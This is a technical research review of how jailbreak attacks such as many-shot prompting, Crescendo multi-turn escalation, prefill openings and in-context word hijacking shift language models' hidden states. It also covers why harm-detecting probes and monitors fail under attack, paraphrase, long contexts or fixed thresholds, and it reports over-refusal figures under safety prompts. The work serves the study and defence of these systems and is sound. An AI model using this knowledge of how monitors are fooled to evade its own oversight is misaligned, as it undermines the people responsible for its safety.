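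Retrained accuracy can mislead on its own. In the example, a harmful-only shift of −8 would move the harmful prompts past the benign ones to a mean of −6. A retrained threshold would again separate the classes perfectly, but the classes would have switched sides, and the frozen AUROC would fall to almost 0. Some concept directions flip like this during a conversation, so both measurements are useful.

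Zhou and colleagues report none of these three results, either for the original model or for the version they trained to resist the attack. They had already computed the scores to calculate accuracy, so two of the three would have required no new experiment. The probe result supports the claim that harmful prompts crossed the clean boundary, but it does not show whether harmful prompts moved selectively or whether the classes became less separable.

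In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning moved both benign and harmful completions down a frozen probe's axis, and the probe stopped flagging the harmful ones although the two classes stayed separable. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports a similar mismatch in fine-tuned models, where the ranking stayed good but the threshold failed. It also tests a repair that resets the threshold using only benign prompts. Accuracy then ranged from 0.45 to 0.97, while labelling every prompt harmful would have scored 0.67 because two-thirds of the test prompts were harmful. Resetting the threshold therefore seems to work well in some cases and fail in others, even when much of the ranking survives.

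### The same pattern without an attack

A classifier can also be highly accurate on benign prompts and almost always wrong on harmful ones when nobody is attacking the model. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the final-layer last-token states of seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each classifier learned to distinguish between one collection of harmful prompts and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

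The researchers then tested the classifiers on collections left out of training. Accuracy ranged from 79.2% to 95.2% on Dolly, another benign collection, and from 0.0% to 43.4% on the harmful collections HarmBench and AdvBench. A classifier for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct trained on ForbiddenQuestions correctly classified 94.6% of Dolly but only 0.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% of AdvBench. These figures are similar to those from DSQwen2-14B under attack, although here only the source of the prompts changed.

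Results this far below chance suggest that the classifier had learned a feature that tended to predict the wrong label in the new data. One plausible candidate is the form of the request. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench mostly contain instructions, so a classifier could do well in training by telling questions from instructions.

The collapse in DSQwen2-14B must still be a real effect of the history, because Zhou and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect on held-out prompts without one. It is unclear which property of the history was responsible. The history contained harmful answers, but it was also long, conversational and full of reasoning traces, and the probes were trained on single prompts with none of these features. Like the behavioural tests, the probe experiment did not include an ordinary conversation of the same length for comparison.

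Context length alone can make probes less accurate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats the move from short to long contexts as a separate obstacle for probes that monitor a deployed model. Training on long contexts lowered the error rate to about 2.38% but made training 22 times as expensive. Two probe designs trained only on short contexts did almost as well, and the better one had an error rate of 2.53%. So when a simple probe fails on a long context, its design may be at fault, and the hidden states may still contain the information it was meant to find.

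Probes that read only one token are especially fragile. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that typing errors can break them. A typing error sharply rotates the hidden state at the affected token, but the effect fades within a handful of later tokens, so a probe placed slightly further along works again. Such a brief effect is unlikely to explain the result on DSQwen2-14B, because an attack history ends well before the last token and still affects the hidden state there. But it shows that a probe's output can change without any change in what the user wants.

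Thresholds are a particular weak point. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests probes trained on base models in four model families. The probes ranked harmful and benign prompts about equally well in two later versions of each model, even though the safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. The accuracies that Zhou and colleagues report depend on this kind of fixed threshold.

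### Do probes detect harm or wording?

Wang and colleagues compared their classifiers with naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that used only which words and short phrases occurred in each prompt, to find out how much of the classifiers' accuracy could come from wording alone. Naive Bayes had an accuracy of 0.84 to 1.00, and above 0.95 for most pairs of datasets. It could therefore nearly match the classifiers on familiar data without access to the model's internal states.

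The researchers also rewrote harmful prompts to make their content harmless while keeping the sentence structure. A classifier that tracked harm should have labelled these prompts benign, but across three models and four collections, the classifiers did so for only 8.0% to 37.0% of them. The share rose to between 82.7% and 100% when the researchers rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench to remove the original sentence patterns, which indicates that the classifiers had relied heavily on phrasing.

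Individual words also affected the classifiers. XSTest includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, and the classifiers wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these requests. Changing the layer or the type of classifier didn't solve the problem. On one model, logistic regression and a small neural network both scored 99.0% on familiar data but only about 23% to 30% on the harmless rewrites.

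The models themselves were much more accurate than the probe. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified between 96.5% and 100% correctly on the four collections tested. The information was available in the model, but the probe had not been trained to extract it. Similarly, when a frozen probe classifies an attacked prompt as benign, the model may still recognise the request as harmful.

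An untrained network is a useful baseline because it can't have learned what harm is. Maruyama and Pace measured harmfulness directions in 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of training to the final instruction-tuned model. Their report is exploratory, and the online forum LessWrong's automatic filter rejected it, so it deserves less weight than the published studies. At each checkpoint, they drew a line from the average state of benign Alpaca prompts to the average state of harmful BeaverTails prompts. They then measured how well position along that line ranked new harmful prompts above new benign ones from the same sources.

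AUROC was already about 0.9 at the earliest checkpoints, including those near random initialisation. Even random weights give different tokens different vectors, so a linear classifier can separate the classes by vocabulary alone. When the researchers had a language model paraphrase the test prompts, early AUROC fell to between roughly 0.6 and 0.8. It then rose unevenly during training and was high again in the checkpoints after instruction tuning.

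That later rise is evidence that probes detect more than the words in a prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports mixed results from a different test. Its probes clearly outperformed a classifier that used words alone on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

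How well a detector appears to work depends heavily on the benign prompts in the test. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found this with a different kind of detector, based on how entropy, a measure of uncertainty, changes across layers. It separated harmful from benign prompts less well when the benign set changed from routine requests to harmless prompts on sensitive topics. Zhou and colleagues don't name the collections their probe prompts came from. If the benign and harmful prompts differed in style or vocabulary, some of the near-perfect accuracy without an attack would reflect that difference, and some of the collapse could come from the history masking it.

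### Detectors trained on attacked prompts

A frozen probe fails under attack partly because it was not trained on attacked prompts. Detectors trained on such prompts do much better. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared jailbreak prompts with ordinary benign prompts in eight models. They compressed each layer's hidden states into 20 features per prompt and trained a classifier on those features. Its F1 score, which combines the share of jailbreaks it detected with the share of flagged prompts that were jailbreaks, was high in every model. The two kinds of prompt were already easy to separate in early layers.

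Kadali and Papalexakis read this as a sign that the models encode adversarial intent soon after they receive the input. Their design can't distinguish intent from packaging, however. The jailbreak prompts consisted mostly of role-play, invented personas and instructions to ignore safety rules, and no benign requests came in the same wrapping. In the notation used earlier, the difference between the average jailbreak and the average clean benign prompt is

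$$(\mu_h + \Delta_h) - \mu_b = r + \Delta_h$$

The difference between the representations of attacked harmful prompts and clean benign prompts is the clean gap plus the whole drift that the attack causes in harmful prompts. If both classes received the attack, the difference would be $r + \delta$, the clean gap plus only the class-specific shift. A detector like the one Kadali and Papalexakis trained can therefore work very well even if the attack shifts benign and harmful prompts identically. It may detect that a jailbreak is present but not whether the request inside it is harmful.

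The results across models fit this explanation. The separation also appeared in base models, which had no safety training, and in an "abliterated" version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose safety behaviour had been removed. Unusual wording would stand out in all of these models, whether or not they had learned to refuse.

Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifier to intervene on the abliterated model. For each prompt, they skipped the layers whose features looked most like those of a jailbreak. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks from producing harmful text and left the replies to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact. They counted truncated, repetitive and incoherent replies to jailbreaks as successful defenses, so some of the effect may come from breaking the model's output. The result suggests that the skipped layers matter for answering these prompts, but it doesn't identify a representation of harm.

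In *NeuroBreak*, layer-by-layer probes trained on a dataset extended with attacks reached 76% accuracy in shallow layers and 93% in later ones, so a retrained probe would plausibly recover some of the separation that a frozen probe loses. But a long counter-aligned history is a different kind of attack. A clean test would train and evaluate the probe on benign and harmful prompts that all follow the same history.

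### Which boundary holds up on unfamiliar prompts

Even without attacks, the method used to draw the boundary affects how well it works on different data. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared several methods in nine instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using seven safety benchmarks. At every layer, they measured a prompt's position in three ways: its distances to the average benign and harmful states, its distances to the nearest training prompts of each class, and its score on a fitted linear boundary.

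They first compared which features of these measurements were most useful. Features describing a prompt's position, such as how far it lay on the harmful side and in how many layers, gave an AUROC of 0.954 on familiar benchmarks. Features describing how the position changed from one layer to the next gave 0.900, and adding them to the position features barely helped. The most useful information was therefore which side of the boundary a prompt was on and how consistently it stayed there across layers. Zhou and colleagues found that harmful prompts under their attack were on the wrong side in most layers, so this type of detector would probably fail too unless it had been trained on attacked prompts.

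Sim and Park then trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. The table gives the AUROC for each way of measuring position, used alone. The right-hand column averages the AUROC over the three benchmarks they had labeled hard before comparing the methods.

| Position measured by | Familiar benchmarks | Hard benchmarks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class averages | 0.883 | 0.837 |
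| Distance to nearest prompts | 0.942 | 0.789 |
| Fitted linear boundary | 0.950 | 0.825 |

The fitted boundary was much better than the class averages on familiar data but slightly worse on the hard unfamiliar benchmarks. Sim and Park also measured the separation between the two classes, dividing the gap between the class means by the spread within each class. On the hard benchmarks, each left out of training in turn, the fitted boundary kept about 31% of the separation it had on the training benchmarks, whereas the class averages kept about 95%.

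Logistic regression uses whatever best separates the training prompts, including small, consistent differences between datasets. Classifying by class averages is less selective, so its accuracy benefits less from such differences and drops less when they disappear. Zhou and colleagues used logistic regression, the more brittle method, so repeating their test with the clean class averages would show how much of the collapse depends on that choice. Sim and Park tested only single-turn prompts, so it is unknown whether class averages would also work after a long hostile conversation.

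## Harmful requests tracked as the context grows

Several researchers have tracked hidden states for harmful requests while adding one example or one turn at a time to the context. This shows whether more hostile text moves the hidden states further, which a single before-and-after comparison can't show. However, most of these studies placed only harmful requests after the hostile text, so they measure $\Delta_h$, the average drift of harmful prompts, but not $\Delta_b$, the average drift of benign prompts.

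### How success grows with the number of examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of how an attack strengthens with length. The attack places up to hundreds of example exchanges, called shots, before a harmful request. On Claude 2.0, it failed completely with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. In a test of malign personality traits, about 128 shots were enough to make all five models compared adopt the behaviour in the examples.

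The growth followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ shots})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left-hand side measures the model's resistance, which falls as the harmful reply becomes more likely. $C$ sets the initial resistance, $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls as shots are added, and $K$ is its lower limit.

Suppose the reply is a single word, with $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. The probability of the harmful reply is then about 0.005% with 1 shot, 8% with 16, 29% with 64 and 54% with 256. Resistance falls smoothly, but harmful replies are almost absent at first and then rise steeply. A gradual drift in hidden states is therefore compatible with an apparently sudden loss of refusal.

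Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions. Because of this similarity, Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the work, treats the attack as a special case of in-context learning. Ordinary safety training raised initial resistance but did not lower $\alpha$, so a long enough context could still overcome that resistance. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports the same kind of power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

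Anil and colleagues also replaced the usual user and assistant markers with other labels. Over successive examples, the model's internal representations of the new labels came to resemble those of the usual markers. The last token of a chat prompt is usually one of these markers, so some of the drift measured at that token could come from the model learning the format of the conversation.

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) found in *PANDAS* that adding more shots did not consistently strengthen the attack. They suggest that safety training aimed at one particular shot count could produce an uneven pattern.

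The content of the examples matters too. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) mixed examples of an assistant answering harmful requests with examples of it answering harmless ones. They used 4 to 128 examples in total and tested four models on 1,404 harmful requests. The two kinds of example had different effects in every model, so the models learned more from them than just that the assistant complies.

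Dai and Patel then held the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones before them. Compliance with harmful requests fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, did not change significantly in OLMo-3.1-32B, and rose very slightly in GPT-OSS-20B. Because a longer context weakened the attack in the first two models, length alone can't explain why many-shot attacks work on them. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues had no harmless history of equal length for comparison. Dai and Patel's results help with that problem only for behaviour, because they did not measure hidden states.

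In Dai and Patel's tests, GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, however many harmful examples it saw, whereas Zhou and colleagues' attack usually succeeded on it with 16 shots. This is likely because Dai and Patel's examples had no reasoning traces. Zhou and colleagues' attack also failed on this model without them.

### From one shot to sixteen

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, looked for a change inside models that corresponds to this growth. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, placing 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a harmful query and recording the last-token state. They plotted these states on two axes from a PCA fitted only on clean prompts, half benign and half harmful.

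In both models, the states lay among the harmful prompts with one shot and formed a separate cluster entirely on the benign side with 16. The clusters for 2, 4 and 8 shots lay between these two in order of shot count. This ordering is the best evidence in the study, because a quirk of one particular context would be unlikely to produce it at five shot counts in two models.

Chen and colleagues also call the movement near-linear and compare it to adding vectors, with each shot contributing a small, consistent displacement. They interpret this as temporary fine-tuning and base a defence called SafeEnd on that interpretation. But the order of the clusters doesn't show that the steps were equal. Of the 15 shots added between 1 and 16, 8 come after the eighth, so equal steps would put more than half of the total movement between the 8-shot and 16-shot clusters. If the steps shrank as shots were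 added, the clusters would be more evenly spaced. The paper doesn't report distances that would distinguish these cases, nor does it state the layer or the number of queries.

A state's position on the map also predicts the model's reply poorly. In Qwen2.5-7B, all the states were on the benign side at 16 shots, but even with 32 to 256 shots, the attack succeeded on at most 39.5% of HarmBench requests. (The paper gives conflicting figures for 32 shots, 22.0% and 39.5%, from different tests.) In Llama-3.1-8B, success peaked at 63.5% with 64 shots. If the plotted queries were typical, many requests crossed to the benign side without getting a harmful answer.

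### Two maps of the same movement

Chen and colleagues describe harmful requests moving to the benign side, while Zhou and colleagues describe both classes moving together. These findings may not conflict, because the same data could show either pattern depending on which prompts were used to fit the PCA.

Suppose a history shifts every prompt 20 units at right angles to the line between the benign and harmful centres. It also shifts harmful prompts 6 units along that line, towards the benign centre. On a map fitted to clean and attacked prompts together, like the one Zhou and colleagues used, both classes would appear to move in roughly the same direction.

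On axes fitted only on clean prompts, the sideways push would disappear unless clean prompts also vary in that direction. Benign prompts would seem to stay where they were, while harmful ones moved towards them. Let the columns of $P$ be the two fitted axes, at right angles and each of length 1. The map then shows only $P^{\top}\Delta_h$, and the share of the squared drift that it captures is

$$\frac{\lVert P^{\top}\Delta_h \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_h \rVert^2}$$

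If one of the clean axes runs along the line between the classes and the other captures none of the sideways push, this share is $6^2/(6^2 + 20^2)$, or about 8%. The map would show movement towards the benign region accurately but leave out most of the change the history caused in the hidden state. Axes fitted on clean prompts are better for testing whether harmful requests approach the region where benign requests normally lie, but worse for judging how much of the drift the two classes share.

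Even along the line between the classes, harmful and benign prompts could move together. Suppose the gap between them is 10 units without any shots, and 16 shots move harmful prompts 8 units towards the benign side. The gap shrinks to 2 units if benign prompts stay where they are, but remains 10 if they also move 8 units in the same direction. A plot that tracks only harmful requests looks the same in both cases.

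Chen and colleagues put no benign requests after their harmful examples, so their plots can't separate these possibilities. A simple control would be to place the same examples before benign prompts and project the results onto the same axes. Zhou and colleagues had benign prompts with the same history, but didn't report how far the representations of those prompts moved towards or away from those of the harmful ones.

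### Adding turns instead of examples

An attacker can also build up a context through a real conversation. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, starts with innocuous questions and moves towards a harmful answer by building on the model's replies. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues studied it in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), using the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers are extra training that turns the hidden states for harmful content at right angles to their original direction, which disrupts harmful replies.

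In earlier tests, circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of single-turn attacks to 3.8%. But automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the model without them.

To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks by hand. They kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how many of the most recent turns the model received with it. They then read the hidden states at every token of that answer. Because the answer's words were identical, any change in their hidden states had to come from the preceding context.

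Unlike measuring the last-token state of the prompt, this measurement shows how the model represents an answer it has already written, and only indirectly how it came to write that answer.

The researchers classified these states with a small neural network trained on 2,400 benign and 2,400 harmful single-turn exchanges. Its accuracy on held-out tokens was 99.7% for the ordinary model and 99.9% for the protected one. The researchers appear to have split the data by token, so tokens from one response could be in both the training and test sets. Accuracy on new responses may therefore be lower.

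In both models, the share of the answer's tokens classified as harmful tended to fall as the conversation got longer. The drop was usually steepest when the researchers restored the turn just before the final one, though one of the five conversations was an exception. With the full conversation included, the answer's states lay closer to the benign training data than to the harmful data. When a direct harmful request replaced the conversation, the classifier labelled many more tokens of the same answer as harmful.

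PCA plots, fitted on the single-turn exchanges, were consistent with this but added little evidence for the ordinary model. The two plotted components explained only 6.7% of the variance in its states and barely separated even the single-turn benign and harmful exchanges. The two classes were much more clearly separated in the protected model, as expected from its training.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then merged all the earlier turns into a single user message to test which parts of the conversation mattered. The classifications barely changed, and the attack generally still worked. But Zhou and colleagues, who studied reasoning models, found that their attack was much weaker when they put the examples in one user message. The two studies used different models and attacks, so how much a model relies on the markers for each speaker may vary.

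In another test, the researchers stopped the model from attending to its own earlier replies. This raised the share of tokens classified as harmful in some conversations but had much less effect in others. The final answer stayed at the same position in the text, so position alone can't explain the increases. In the conversations where the share rose, the content of the earlier replies had helped move the answer towards the benign region.

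The study doesn't show how much of the movement is specific to harmful content. Researchers could test this by placing the same harmful answers after unrelated, harmless turns. If the classifier then labelled fewer tokens harmful, at least part of the effect would come from having earlier turns, whatever their content. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that their classifier may have responded to some other difference between single-turn exchanges and Crescendo conversations.

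*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a steady drift away from refusal-related representations in role-play conversations, again for requests that a model should refuse.

### When a harmless word takes on a harmful meaning

In some successful attacks, part of the model's internal state moves in a direction associated with harm. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) studied contexts that lead a model to treat a harmless word as a stand-in for a harmful one. The final request contains only the harmless word, but the model may answer the harmful request it stands for. The attack reached a 74% success rate on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with one sentence of context.

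Yona and colleagues used two methods to read the harmless word's hidden state at successive layers. One of them, the logit lens, takes a state from an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally converts the final state into scores for the next token. This roughly shows which words the state resembles. In one example from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the harmless word's state decoded to the harmful word in later layers, while most of the surrounding words were unaffected. The readings were noisy, and they used them only as a coarse check.

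Patchscopes uses the model itself to interpret the state. The researchers copy the state into a separate prompt designed to make the model repeat whatever the state represents, then read what the model writes next. Across 29 harmful requests in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, readings from early layers mostly gave the harmless meaning, and readings from later layers increasingly gave the harmful one.

The timing may explain why refusal fails. Yona and colleagues used the method of Arditi and colleagues to find where refusal could be controlled most effectively, which was layer 12 of 32. At that layer, the word's state still carried its harmless meaning. A later token can only pick up what earlier tokens' states already contain, so a meaning that forms after layer 12 would arrive too late for a check made there. Yona and colleagues compare this to a software bug in which a value changes after a program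 checks it but before the program uses it.

They also consider another explanation, that the word's state mixes both meanings, with enough of the harmful one to shape the answer but too little to trigger refusal. As support, they cite Gemma-3-27B, which gave harmful answers after one example and refused more often with further examples, the reverse of the usual many-shot pattern. The result could also fit the timing explanation if further examples made the harmful meaning appear in earlier layers.

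The Patchscopes readings can't distinguish between the two, because the model had failed to refuse all 29 requests. Comparing them with refused requests would show whether the harmful meaning appears earlier, or more strongly, when the model refuses. The readings also describe a single word, whereas Chen and colleagues measured drift in the last-token state, which can draw on the whole prompt. A word can therefore take on a harmful meaning even if the last-token state remains on the benign side.

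## The same measurements under safety instructions, ordinary conversation and harmless text

Benign and harmful requests also shift in the same direction when the added text is meant to make the model safer. Zheng, Yin and colleagues reported this in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024), two years before Zhou and colleagues found it under attack, so a shared shift isn't specific to attacks. Ordinary conversation can change representations far more selectively, reversing how a model represents some statements without changing others. Text with no harmful content can also produce some of the changes that researchers attribute to attacks.

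### Safety instructions move both kinds of request

A safety prompt is text placed before a user's request that tells the model to behave safely. Zheng and colleagues tested two explanations of why such prompts work. The first is that models might be poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and a safety prompt could help them recognise harm. The second is that models might already recognise harm but fail to refuse, and a safety prompt could make refusal more likely. The first explanation predicts that a safety prompt widens the gap between the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests. For the second, it would be enough for both to shift towards refusal.

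The researchers had GPT-3.5 write pairs of harmful and harmless questions around the same verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge, so that wording and length would not separate the two classes. They dropped pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused and checked the rest by hand. The final set had 100 harmful questions, averaging 14.0 tokens, and 100 harmless ones, averaging 13.8.

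Eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters were given harmful and harmless questions, with no safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. The last-token state at the final layer was recorded for each question, and one PCA was fitted to all the states. Even without a safety prompt, a straight line largely separated the harmful questions from the harmless ones. The safety prompts didn't make that separation noticeably clearer. They shifted the states for both kinds of question in similar directions, usually with some movement in the direction in which refusals became more frequent.

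The models' replies changed accordingly. The table gives results under the official Llama 2 safety prompt for five of the models and the average of all eight.

| Model | Harmful answered, no prompt | Harmful answered, safety prompt | Harmless refused, no prompt | Harmless refused, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 0% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| CodeLlama-instruct | 4% | 1% | 6% | 20% |
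| Vicuna-v1.5 | 21% | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| Orca-2 | 54% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Mistral-instruct-v0.1 | 65% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| Average of eight models | 37.0% | 5.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% |

Llama-2-chat already refused every harmful question, so the safety prompt only made it refuse more harmless ones.

The hidden-state evidence shares some weaknesses with the later attack study. The researchers judged separation mainly from two-dimensional plots, although they also looked at other components. At the final layer, movement towards refusal may mostly reflect a greater tendency to begin with an apology. Zhao and colleagues found that states at the end of the prompt mainly track refusal, so a measurement there could miss an improvement in how states at the end of the request represent harm.

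Zheng and colleagues have better evidence from tuning the safety prompt. They trained its token vectors with two main objectives. One moved harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it, and the other kept the two kinds easy to tell apart. On a separate set of 100 harmful questions, average compliance was 9.8% with the original prompt and 1.6% after tuning. It was 1.8% when they left out the objective for telling the two kinds apart, but 7.8% when they left out the refusal objective, so sharpening the distinction did little by itself. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the refusal objective also uses the harmful and harmless labels and so teaches the distinction indirectly.

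Tuning also lowered refusals of new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%. A context can therefore be designed to move harmful and harmless questions in opposite directions.

### Willingness to refuse and ability to discriminate

Signal detection theory offers a way to look for a common shift in behaviour alone. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to 13 models. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests it refuses. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Then

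$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here $d'$ measures how well refusals distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones, and $c$ measures reluctance to refuse. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score passes a threshold, and the scores for safe and unsafe requests follow bell curves of equal width. Shifting both sets of scores by the same amount changes $c$ but not $d'$, while shifting them by different amounts changes $d'$.

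The percentages in the table above can be converted in this way if they are treated as simple rates, with a small correction for zeros. For Vicuna, adding the safety prompt leaves $d'$ at 3.0 and lowers $c$ from 0.69 to −0.11, as a common shift predicts. For Orca-2, $d'$ rises from 2.5 to 3.7, so a common shift may not be the whole explanation. But Orca-2 refused none of the 100 harmless questions without the prompt, so its starting $d'$ is sensitive to the correction.

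Gupta and Tanwisuth kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The prompts emphasised eight priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification, at three levels of detail. All 13 models were more willing to refuse under refusal-focused prompts than under answer-focused ones. The choice of priority explained 28.6% of the variation in $c$ that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 8.0% for $d'$. More detailed instructions lowered average $c$ from 0.506 to 0.363, but the change in $d'$, from 2.36 to 2.41, wasn't statistically significant.

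This result supports the behavioural side of the earlier finding in newer models, but the study measured no hidden states. It tested its three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests each. An automated judge labelled the replies. A human rater checked 105 of them and agreed with the judge on 68.6%.

### Conversations that reverse some answers and spare others

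In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a finding in Gemma 3 27B that a common shift can't explain. They gave the model yes/no questions with each possible answer filled in and recorded the hidden state at the answer. They then used logistic regression on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to find a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones.

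Let $\phi(q,a)$ be the score of answer $a$ to question $q$ along this direction, with $a^+$ the factual answer and $a^-$ the non-factual one. The researchers summed the difference over all questions:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q,a^+) - \phi(q,a^-)\big]$$

A conversation that raises or lowers every score equally leaves this margin unchanged, so the margin measures the part of the drift along the direction that differs between factual and non-factual answers. If the margin becomes negative, non-factual answers score higher overall than factual ones.

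The first test was a game in which the user asked for the opposite of the true answer. After a few turns, factual and non-factual answers had swapped places along the factuality direction. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. These directions might only have tracked which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers added examples from the game to the training data for the factuality direction. They did not do the same for the ethics direction, so their evidence about ethics is weaker.

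The improved factuality direction still reversed in longer conversations, but only for questions about the conversation's topic. Answers to general science questions kept roughly their original separation. In one conversation the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it made claims about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The model's own answers also changed mainly on questions about the conversation's topic. Accuracy on general questions fell only from 99.0% to 95.0% in both conversations, but it fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions related to the chakra conversation and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness.

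In the consciousness conversation, all the topic-related answers also drifted somewhat towards the non-factual side. This common shift happened alongside a reversal, which a plot of only the average movement would not have shown.

The model's role in the conversation seems to affect the representation more than the subject does. Replaying a conversation written by another model had much the same effect as holding a real one. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the representation shifted back and forth with the side being argued. Science fiction stories, presented as stories, changed it much less. This fits the weakness of the single-message baseline in Zhou and colleagues' study.

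The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, which may not be capable enough to make much use of a long context. The researchers could reproduce only the opposite-answer game in Qwen3 14B, because the model was unreliable on the subtler questions even without a conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering, or pushing the hidden states along a chosen direction. They fitted a new direction at the token before the answer, where it could still influence the output. With no prior conversation, the push made the model more likely to answer yes. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer no to questions related to the topic. After the consciousness conversation, it still made yes more likely. A direction that works on short prompts, and even in one long conversation, may fail or have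 the opposite effect in another.

These results show that drift can depend on how closely a question relates to the earlier conversation. If researchers follow a harmful history with harmful requests on similar subjects and benign requests on unrelated ones, they could mistake an effect of topic for an effect of harmfulness. The results come from a small number of conversations and concern factuality, so they don't show that a harmfulness direction would reverse under attack.

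### A harmless opening can lower a harm reading

In a prefill attack, an attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied this in small open models. The added words come after the prompt, so they don't change the model's state at the prompt's last token, where most studies measure drift. Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests still fell from 100% to 3%.

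Kwon also projected hidden states at the start of the reply onto a direction taken from a probe for harmful prompts. The projection was 2.80 when the model replied freely and 0.22 under the attack. It was even lower when the forced opening introduced harmless text instead, after the same harmful requests: −0.82 for a fun fact and −0.11 for a poem. The drop under the attack therefore does not by itself show that the attack suppressed the model's representation of harm. Kwon concluded that the projection reflected the text at the measured position and treated the measurement only as an illustration.

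The harmless openings also reduced refusal rates to between 0% and 7%, so a low projection may still be linked to a failure to refuse. But a low projection isn't specific to harmful compliance, because the replies produced with the poem opening contained no harmful instructions.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a second study of forced openings, found a similar mismatch between internal readings and behaviour. Two versions of the same neutral opening both moved a base model's hidden states towards those typical of reasoning traces, but led to different rates of refusal and harmful replies.

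Kwon got more direct evidence from patching, which means replacing or adding to hidden states while a model runs. Replacing the state at the start of the reply with the average state for harmful prompts brought refusal back to 100%. The average state for benign prompts did the same, so the replacement had probably just broken the forced continuation. Adding the harm direction across the reply was a gentler intervention, and it restored 48% of refusals, compared with 14% for random directions of equal size. Adding the full difference between the states of refusing and complying replies restored 74% on new prompts when applied to the first half of the reply, while a random vector of equal size restored none.

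Some of the attack's effect also appears without safety training. Kwon cut the early reply's attention to the forced opening in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no such training. The share of replies with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% after an equal cut in attention to other tokens. The forced opening therefore appears to work largely through the model's ordinary tendency to continue text consistently.

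### Long contexts without harmful content

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They filled contexts of the same length with harmful question-and-answer examples, harmless ones, a mixture of both, ordinary prose or meaningless text, then asked the models 50 clearly harmful questions.

Harmless examples led to about as many harmful replies as harmful examples did, and to consistently more in the Llama models. In several models, prose and meaningless text could also match or exceed the harmful examples. When the researchers packed different numbers of harmful examples into the same length, the attack's success followed length more closely than the number of examples. Success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

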